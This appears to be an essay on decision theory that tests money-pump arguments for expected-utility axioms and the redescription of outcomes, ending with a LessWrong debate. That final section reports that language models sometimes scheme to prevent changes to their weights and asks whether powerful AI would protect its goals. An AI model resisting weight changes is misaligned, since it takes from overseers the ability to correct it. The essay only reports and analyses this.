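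Completeness is probably the hardest axiom to defend. An agent that can't compare Bangkok with Cardiff, with or without an extra £10, might swap Cardiff with £10 for Bangkok, and then Bangkok for plain Cardiff, losing £10. It can avoid this by refusing anything worse than what it has already given up. This never requires it to act against a preference, since it doesn't prefer plain Cardiff to Bangkok. Gustafsson objects that plain Cardiff is still a permissible choice once the £10 is out of reach, so he builds a longer money pump in which the agent pays early to avoid the risk of choosing badly later. But that pump also relies on separability, so it doesn't work against an agent that lets its past choices decide between options it can't compare.

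Some critics think that money-pump arguments prove too much, because expected-utility maximisers can be pumped as well. Suppose a dealer offers an agent more and more money in an endless series of trades, but if the agent accepts every trade, it must give all the money back and pay a penalty. Each trade looks worth accepting, but an agent that accepts them all ends up worse off than if it had accepted none. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight can't be rationally required to accept them all, because if it expected to do so it would refuse the first. He concedes that it must stop somewhere, and that wherever it stops it could have had more. He therefore takes it as a sign of irrationality when an agent pays for what it could have kept for free, but not when it only misses a sure gain.

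Gustafsson also assumes that the agent's preferences stay constant throughout each tree, a premise that bears directly on the consistency hypothesis. The procedure that values money by its square root on Mondays and by the plain amount on Tuesdays satisfies independence on both days, but its preferences change between them. Suppose that on Monday an agent who follows this procedure is due to receive £40 on Friday. On Tuesday a dealer will let the agent swap the £40 for an even chance of £100, at no charge. On Monday the dealer offers to cancel that swap for £1. The agent then values £39 at about 6.2 and the gamble at 5, and knows that it would accept the gamble on Tuesday, so it pays the £1. It could have kept the full £40 by refusing both offers.

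So failing the hypothesis costs money in the same way as violating independence, and no gate is needed. It is less clear what the loss proves. Monday's preferences and Tuesday's each fit a utility function, so we can't blame either, and people sensibly pay to restrain their later selves when they lock up their savings. The pump shows that the two days' preferences conflict, but not that the agent was irrational on either day.

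Sensitivity to wording is even easier to exploit, because the dealer writes the offers. The agent that values Bangkok differently under the two wordings will pay £1 to swap Bangkok for a gamble with a 60% chance of Cardiff and a 40% chance of Amsterdam, if the dealer mentions only the chance of Amsterdam. It will pay another £1 to swap back when the dealer mentions only the chance of Cardiff. If it recognises that the second offer reverses the first and settles on one value for Bangkok, the losses stop, but then it satisfies the description half of the hypothesis.

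### Can an agent keep to its plan?

A resolute agent escapes Gustafsson's money pump, so his argument depends on ruling out resoluteness. He examines six ways of being resolute. Suppose the agent with the risky ticket planned to refuse the 3,000, and the gate has just opened.

The agent might refuse the 3,000 even though it prefers to take it. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because an agent's overall preference already takes account of everything it cares about. Before the gate, the plan led to the risky ticket, which the agent preferred to the safe one. Now the alternative is a sure 3,000, and the plan no longer gets the agent what it wants.

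Or it might change its preferences when it adopts the plan, so that the 3,000 no longer tempts it. It then avoids the loss by giving up the preferences it was defending. Gustafsson counts defeating a money pump this way as a victory for money-pump arguments.

Perhaps adopting the plan makes the agent unable to accept the 3,000. Gustafsson doubts that plans work like this. Even if they did, binding oneself would be an option that the original problem doesn't include, and we could make it too expensive to use.

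The agent might instead have a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that this belongs among its ordinary preferences, which leads to the fifth approach, where the agent cares whether it has kept to its plan. He finds that irrational too, because having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons behind it have gone, and a lost opportunity is a sunk cost. On the sixth approach, the agent follows its plan unless it prefers not to. This helps an agent that can't compare Bangkok with Cardiff, but not one that strictly prefers the 3,000.

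Machina's agent avoids the first two objections. It still counts the risk it has escaped, so it prefers the gamble both before and after the gate opens. It therefore neither acts against its preferences nor revises them. Ihor makes a similar reply to Thornley, who had raised Gustafsson's objections in the comments. Ihor argues that the dilemma works only if the agent's real preferences at each point depend solely on the remaining options.

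That is separability again, and Gustafsson would ask why a risk that came to nothing should still matter. A money pump can't answer that question, because it assumes separability. The pump is a real problem for the sophisticated agent, which accepts separability and loses money by its own standards. Against an agent that rejects separability, Gustafsson has to rely on his direct arguments about preferences and sunk costs.

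One commenter on the essay argues that an agent that rejects separability also loses out, since it turns down an option it would like better. The commenter asks why a money pump should count as an objection if this loss doesn't. The two losses differ, though. The sophisticated agent loses 10 whatever happens. The resolute agent turns down 3,000 for a gamble that usually pays 4,000, so we can call its choice a mistake only if we already think it should ignore the risk it has faced.

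Another commenter dislikes resolute choice for a more practical reason, because it depends on a special moment at which the agent fixes its strategy, and that moment is hard to identify outside toy problems. The disappointed agent gambles behind a 25% gate but would take the 3,000 behind a 60% gate, so if it has passed through several gates, its choice depends on which of them it counts.

Ihor's own example of a resolute agent comes from ergodicity economics, an approach developed by Ole Peters and others. The approach evaluates a repeated gamble by how fast one person's wealth grows over time, instead of by the average over many people. This amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth when winnings compound, and expected winnings when they add up. Ihor argues that such an agent violates independence, because its attitude to risk depends on the process it is in, but is safe from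 money pumps because it sticks to its strategy.

Several commenters doubt the first part. An agent that always maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth satisfies independence, and it makes the same bets as Ihor's agent when winnings compound. Ihor replies that the two bet differently when winnings add rather than compound. With £100, for instance, an agent that maximises expected winnings accepts a coin toss for a gain of £60 or a loss of £50, and one that maximises expected log wealth refuses it. His critic answers that the second agent is wiser about bets of that size and that the two nearly agree about small ones. Another objection is that an expected-utility maximiser also sticks to its plans, so doing so doesn't set Ihor's agent apart. Ihor would need a case in which his agent sticks to its plan even though a different choice would come out better if it reconsidered later.

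The most awkward case for separability in the comments is a version of Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue someone stranded in a desert only if he predicts that they will pay him $100 on reaching the city. An agent that satisfies separability won't pay, because paying gains it nothing once it is safe. The driver predicts this and leaves the agent to die. If the agent values its life at $1 million, it would pay $999,999 in the desert for a promise of $100.01 back if it hands over the $100 in the city. Paying the driver would then gain it one cent, so he could trust it to pay. A resolute agent would be rescued for just the $100.

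The commenter first thought that the driver could take everything the agent had by repeatedly adding new rewards for not paying and then selling new promises. Someone replied that this works only if the agent is wrong about the future every time, and that any agent who keeps being wrong loses money. The commenter agreed, so only the single payment remains. But that payment is enormous, and the hitchhiker can make it while valuing money and life by one fixed utility function and satisfying all four axioms. Separability causes this loss without any violation of independence. Gustafsson's argument doesn't cover this case, because nothing in his trees depends on a prediction of what the agent will do, but anyone who thinks that avoidable losses reveal a fault should still find one here.

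Steven Byrnes asked in the same thread whether, in a free market full of AI agents, those that satisfy independence would gradually gain control of more resources. One reply was that the answer depends on what we measure, because agents that maximise a given quantity, such as expected resources, will do well when we count that quantity. Byrnes's question is probably the right one for predicting what agents will be like, but nobody in the thread had an answer that didn't depend on the measure.

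### Agents that want more than money

Every pump so far has involved an agent that cares about prizes and fees. Schwarz, in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* (2022), asks whether the argument still works if we assume nothing about the agent's goals. He thinks it falters in two places.

The axioms require preferences over every lottery on the agent's outcomes, and an outcome has to include everything the agent cares about. For some agents, many of those lotteries make no sense. If the mother with one treat cares about fairness, one of her outcomes is "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss". A lottery that gives her this outcome for certain, with no toss, is impossible, so she may have no preference about it. She then violates completeness, but only over a choice she can never face, so nobody can use the violation to take money from her.

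The pumps also require the same outcome to appear at several places in a tree. In the gate example, 3,000 appears both as a sure thing and after a risk. If the agent's outcomes include how it got the money, the 3,000 behind the gate is a different outcome from the sure 3,000, and the dealer may be unable to build the sequence.

Schwarz's repair is to assume that one general rule connects beliefs and desires with choices, whatever a person wants. We can then test a proposed rule on an agent that cares only about its wealth and always prefers more. The lotteries and trees make sense for this agent. If the rule leads the agent into an avoidable loss, it is a bad way to pursue money and so can't be the right rule for everyone. Expected utility passes the test, and Schwarz thinks it is plausibly the simplest rule that does.

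Schwarz presents this as a sketch and points out a gap in it. If an agent avoids pumps, some utility function is guaranteed to fit its choices, but that function may not describe its desires. For example, an agent could value every pound equally and yet rank gambles by the expected square root of its wealth. It would satisfy all the axioms and no dealer could pump it, but it wouldn't be maximising the expected value of what it wants. Schwarz hopes that for an agent with such simple desires, the function we construct from its choices also describes its desires correctly, but he says only that this is arguable.

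The repair also doesn't exclude all rules that violate independence. It excludes those that make a money-loving agent naive or sophisticated, but a resolute agent with the same desires loses nothing to the dealer at the gate and so passes the test. The resolute agent is still open to criticism, because someone interested only in money seems to have no reason to care about a gate that has already opened, whereas the mother does have a reason to care about a toss that has already landed.

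## Deciding whether redescribing outcomes restores expected utility

A guest chooses between tea and wine twice, taking tea in the morning and wine in the evening. If the outcomes are just "tea" and "wine", no single strict ranking fits both choices, so the consistency hypothesis fails. But hardly anyone would call the guest inconsistent, because tea at breakfast and tea late in the evening are different things, and people can like one more than the other.

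Suppose we include the time of drinking in each outcome. There are now four outcomes, and one utility function can cover them all, for example by assigning 3 to morning tea, 0 to morning wine, 1 to evening tea and 4 to evening wine. The two menus no longer share any outcomes, and the guest picks the drink with the higher utility from each. Philosophers call this redescribing, or reindividuating, the outcomes. Hammond did this when he included the fair toss in the mother's outcomes.

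This redescription still allows predictions. If the host asks at breakfast what to serve that evening, the function implies that the guest will say wine. If the guest says tea and then changes their mind at dinner, the time of drinking was the wrong thing to add, because the choice also depends on when they choose. We could add the time of choice as well, but, as Bernheim and Rangel objected, no choice would then give any guidance about another.

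### When only the wording differs

We can also redescribe the outcomes for the agent that values Bangkok differently under two wordings. We split Bangkok into "Bangkok, chosen when the wording gave the chance of Cardiff", with utility 3/4, and "Bangkok, chosen when the wording gave the chance of Amsterdam", with utility 1/2. With Cardiff still at 1 and Amsterdam at 0, a single utility function fits the agent's choices under both wordings.

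The arithmetic works as well as it did for the drinks, but an agent with these utilities would accept up to a one-third risk of Amsterdam just to have the trip to Bangkok described one way rather than the other. Its choices give no evidence that it cares about the wording, because it never chose between the two Bangkoks. If we split Cardiff and Amsterdam by wording too, we could multiply every utility under one wording by ten and the function would fit the choices equally well. The theorem guarantees a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point, but here we have two separate scales, and the conversion between them is arbitrary. For the drinks, the host could find the conversion by offering a choice between wine tonight and a gamble on tea tomorrow morning.

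An agent can reasonably respond to wording when the wording carries information. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) discusses an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which the menu carries the information. Someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but declines when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option reveals what kind of household it is. Similarly, a travel agent who mentions only the chance of Amsterdam may know something about the odds. The customer's beliefs then change with the wording, so the customer faces different lotteries and can choose differently without changing their ranking. But the agent in the Bangkok example knows the odds under both wordings, so its choices can't be justified this way.

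### A utility function for any behaviour

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) uses an example from the philosopher John Broome to show how easily redescription can be taken too far. Maurice prefers staying home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down mountaineering and stay home. If we count staying home as a different outcome depending on what he turned down, his preferences no longer form a cycle. He ranks home instead of Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and home instead of mountaineering last.

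Filipović adds an investor called Herb, who wants only a high return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is also on offer. His preferences look irrational, but splitting "Fiat" into two outcomes makes them transitive, like Maurice's.

Redescribing outcomes can make any decision procedure maximise expected utility. We write into each outcome the menu, the wording, the time, the history and the lottery that led to it. We give an outcome utility 1 if the procedure might choose that lottery in that situation, and 0 if it wouldn't. Every lottery the procedure might choose then has an expected utility of 1, and every other lottery on the menu has 0, so the procedure maximises expected utility. (If we left out the lottery, no utility function could fit the couple who strictly prefer a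 coin toss to either city.) This works for the disappointed agent, for the agent that changes its utility function between Monday and Tuesday, and for a procedure whose choices somebody had picked at random.

If outcomes can be redescribed without limit, no behaviour can violate the consistency hypothesis or the four axioms. Baccelli and Mongin quote Tversky's 1975 remark that the theory then becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints".

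*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts that the rule of maximising expected utility excludes no behaviour by itself, but argues that this isn't necessarily a problem, because many respectable scientific theories make no testable predictions without background assumptions. For example, we can safely assume that players in a world chess tournament want to win and know where the pieces are, and a player's moves can then easily conflict with the rule. This is a good answer for someone who wants to explain behaviour, but it depends on knowing something about chess players besides their moves, and the four axioms don't supply that knowledge.

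### Mixtures that nobody could offer

Redescription also creates a problem for the theorem's proof. The axioms require a ranking of every lottery over the enlarged set of outcomes, and the proof finds an outcome's utility by comparing it with gambles between better and worse ones. To find the utility of mountaineering for Maurice, we would compare it with a gamble between his best outcome, "home instead of Rome", and his worst, "home instead of mountaineering". But if he chose that gamble, he would be turning down mountaineering, not Rome, so nobody could offer him the better prize.

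For the mother who cares about fairness, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the proof needs a gamble between "Abigail gets the treat because her mother picked her" and the same outcome for Benjamin. In that gamble, chance would lead to outcomes that, as described, didn't come about by chance. So either completeness fails again or, if we insist on it, most of the other axioms are no longer plausible. The textbook counts this as a drawback of letting people care about anything, because it removes both a popular way of defining utility and a popular argument for maximising its expectation.

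The more detail we write into the outcomes, the fewer lotteries over them anyone could offer. In the drinks example, a host can easily offer a coin toss between wine tonight and tea tomorrow. But in the construction that fits any procedure, each outcome includes the lottery it came from, so it can't be a prize in any other lottery. The independence axiom then has no possible choices to constrain, because it compares lotteries made by mixing the same prizes in different ways.

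One response is to have agents rank propositions instead of lotteries, as in the theory Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s. In place of a gamble between two outcomes, the agent considers the proposition that one or the other will happen. This is less demanding because the proposition is possible whenever the outcomes themselves are. The mother can consider "one of the children gets the treat because I picked them" without imagining any toss. The theory yields a form of expected utility, but from a different theorem with its own axioms. It may therefore justify the expected utility rule for someone like the mother, but it doesn't show that she satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions.

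### Rescues that explain nothing

Baccelli and Mongin have a further objection to redescription, which applies even when the added detail is plausible. In another of Sen's examples, a polite guest offered small, medium and large slices of cake takes the medium one. When only the small and medium slices are offered, the guest takes the small one to avoid taking the largest. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, since removing the large slice changes the guest's choice between the other two.

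If each outcome's description includes which slices the guest leaves for others, the smaller menu is no longer part of the larger one. The condition then holds only because it has nothing to apply to. Baccelli and Mongin call this logical triviality. They want a redescription under which the axiom would require the puzzling choice.

They make the same charge against describing the slices by rank, as "smallest", "second-largest" and "largest", but here it seems too harsh. The second-largest and the largest are on both the menu of two slices and the menu of three, and the guest takes the second-largest each time, as the condition requires. This description also implies that, if the guest chooses from a pair of larger slices tomorrow, they will take the smaller one again. It places some limit on the guest's choices because the same outcome appears in more than one of them, as evening wine did.

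The Allais paradox is harder to deal with. Suppose we run Raiffa's version of it by drawing one of 100 numbered balls. Balls 1 to 11 open the gate, and the risky option then pays $5 million on balls 1 to 10 and nothing on ball 11. Balls 12 to 100 pay the fallback, which is $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. A common suggestion is that someone who takes the risk and draws ball 11 gets "nothing, with regret" in the first choice but plain "nothing" in the second.

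Baccelli and Mongin object that this applies regret to only one ball. Someone who played safe should also feel regret if one of balls 1 to 10 comes up. If regret depends on comparing what the two options would have paid on each ball, the regrets are the same in both choices, because in each choice the two options pay the same amount on balls 12 to 100. Regret of this kind therefore can't explain why people choose differently in the two cases.

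Disappointment works better because it comes from comparing a result with what the same option could have paid on other balls. In one version of the theory, it depends on how far a result falls below the option's average. The risky option pays $1.39 million on average in the first choice and $0.5 million in the second, so getting nothing is more disappointing in the first, which can reproduce the usual answers. But Baccelli and Mongin point out that this theory violates the sure-thing principle, since the value of a prize on one ball now depends on the prizes on the others. They conclude that no such theory can both explain the paradox and keep the axiom.

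Schwarz replies that he would keep the simple expected-utility rule and constrain the utility function instead. Then "nothing, $1.39 million below average" and "nothing, $0.5 million below average" are different outcomes, and an agent can average its utilities over them as usual. This seems to avoid the violation, which arises only if outcomes are sums of money. But the prediction then comes entirely from the assumption about disappointment, and the axiom still holds only because the two choices no longer share the outcomes needed for the comparison.

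### Limits on what may count as a difference

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He also states this as a requirement of indifference, which lets us split outcomes as finely as we like but requires an agent to be indifferent between them if nothing justifies a preference. If turning down the mountain really is cowardly, that makes staying at home worse, so Maurice may split "home" into two outcomes. The tea drinker's outcomes presumably also differ in a way that justifies a preference. The two Bangkok outcomes don't, since the holiday is the same under either wording, so that agent's choices still conflict.

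Broome's rule restores the content of the hypothesis and the axioms, but it does so by judging particular preferences. He sees this as a problem for followers of David Hume. His 1993 essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* explains that Humeans believe no single preference can be irrational, and that moderate Humeans also believe some patterns of preferences are. Mamou (2018) reconstructs the argument in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Without Broome's rule, any pattern can be redescribed as transitive, but accepting the rule means admitting that some preferences are irrational by themselves, which Humeans deny. Mamou thinks this goes too far. In his view, decision theory assumes that a description captures what matters to the agent, and choosing the description belongs to a separate theory.

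The main difficulty with Broome's rule is knowing what justifies a preference. Filipović develops an objection from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez by changing Maurice's reason. Suppose Maurice would spend his day at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. Staying at home after refusing is a different outcome from staying at home without having refused if feeling silly makes the day worse in a way that counts. But to know whether it counts, we already have to know whether Maurice may reasonably distinguish the two. If feeling silly is enough, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat isn't.

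The philosopher James Dreier objects in *Rational preference* (1996) that Broome's rule could excuse someone for a reason they don't have. If Maurice had never noticed the cycle and didn't mind being a coward, the availability of a good reason wouldn't make his preferences rational. According to Mamou, Dreier would instead ask Maurice whether he prefers "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering, although nobody could ever offer him that choice. Maurice prefers "home instead of Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so he should also prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering if he really treats it as a separate outcome.

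Mamou's counterexample is Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and likes Rome even more, but she gets homesick there if she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's, yet she fails the test because she has no reason to prefer "home instead of Rome" to the mountains. We could fix the test by asking about Rome, the outcome she splits. She should prefer "Rome when home wasn't an option" to staying at home. Mamou considers a similar repair and objects that agents would have to check very many imaginary pairs.

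A bigger problem for Dreier is that no choice could confirm the answers to his questions. Baccelli and Mongin think that asking the person can work in simple cases like the cake, but doubt that it would work for the Allais paradox, where the person may not understand the theorist's distinction. The axioms also don't rule out Herb if he sincerely reports the right imaginary preferences. That may satisfy a Humean, but not someone who wanted the axioms to exclude him.

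Filipović concludes that the proposed limits are either too permissive or unjustified. He suggests leaving the outcomes as they are and accepting that axioms such as transitivity apply only in some domains. They would probably apply to buying shares for profit, but might not apply to choosing holidays. Someone would still have to decide which domains the axioms apply in, which looks about as hard as deciding which differences between outcomes should count.

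### Salamon, Habryka and Byrnes

The same disagreement came up on LessWrong. In *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, Anna Salamon asked whether every mind becomes an expected-utility maximiser as it gets smarter. By a "VNM-agent" she means something with a fixed utility function that it maximises forever. Language models sometimes scheme to prevent changes to their weights, and she wondered whether they were developing as any clever mind would or imitating what people had predicted about them.

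Habryka, another LessWrong writer, thought that money-pump arguments were reason enough to satisfy the axioms. Even someone unsure of their values won't pay for a taxi from New York to San Francisco and another one straight back. Salamon answered with four assumptions that she thinks the theorem relies on:

- Nothing rewards or penalises an agent for running its mind in a particular way. In reality, a ruler who chooses unpopular policies may lose power, and someone who adopts a code of ethics may gain friends.
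- The agent satisfies independence.
- It cares only about the external world, and not about how it makes decisions.
- It can reliably aim its actions at the external outcomes it wants.

Habryka replied that the axioms rely only on the second. This is a correct reading of the theorem, which applies to a ranking of lotteries over any set of outcomes. An agent can care about making decisions calmly, or pay to stay in control of its own hardware, and still rank everything by expected utility if the outcomes include those things.

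Salamon answered that the axioms refer to an agent with preferences, which is hard to interpret without a persistent mind that has them. She is right that applying the theorem requires persistence, because a mind that keeps changing its ranking is in the same position as the agent with one utility function for Monday and another for Tuesday. Persistence is therefore part of the consistency hypothesis, although it isn't an axiom. Her claim that the agent must care only about the external world is weaker, because we can include the decision process in the outcomes, although this creates lotteries that make no sense. She prefers not to do this, and says it is more natural to describe a couple who care about fairness as violating independence than to redescribe what they want.

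Steven Byrnes objected to the money-pump argument. He argued that if he cared only about the state of the world in the distant future, the argument would show that he should maximise expected utility. But if he also cares about other things, he can admit that someone could exploit him and still want to behave that way. And if outcomes may include anything, he argued, the claim that an agent has a utility function is "true but trivial". It doesn't imply that the agent will gather resources or protect its goals from change, which people often expect a powerful AI system to do. Another commenter added that a utility function exists for any pattern of behaviour. The commenter also said that insisting on one definition of a consequence is close to circular, since a loss matters only to an agent that cares about what it has lost.

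Tagging every outcome with its situation proves them right about the extreme case. Byrnes is also right that predictions about seeking resources need an assumption about what the agent wants. But outcomes can include many things besides the distant future without including everything. The tea drinker's outcomes include the time of day, and the axioms still restrict the tea drinker's choices. For example, someone who prefers evening wine to morning tea, and morning tea to evening tea, can't also prefer a coin toss between the two teas to the wine.
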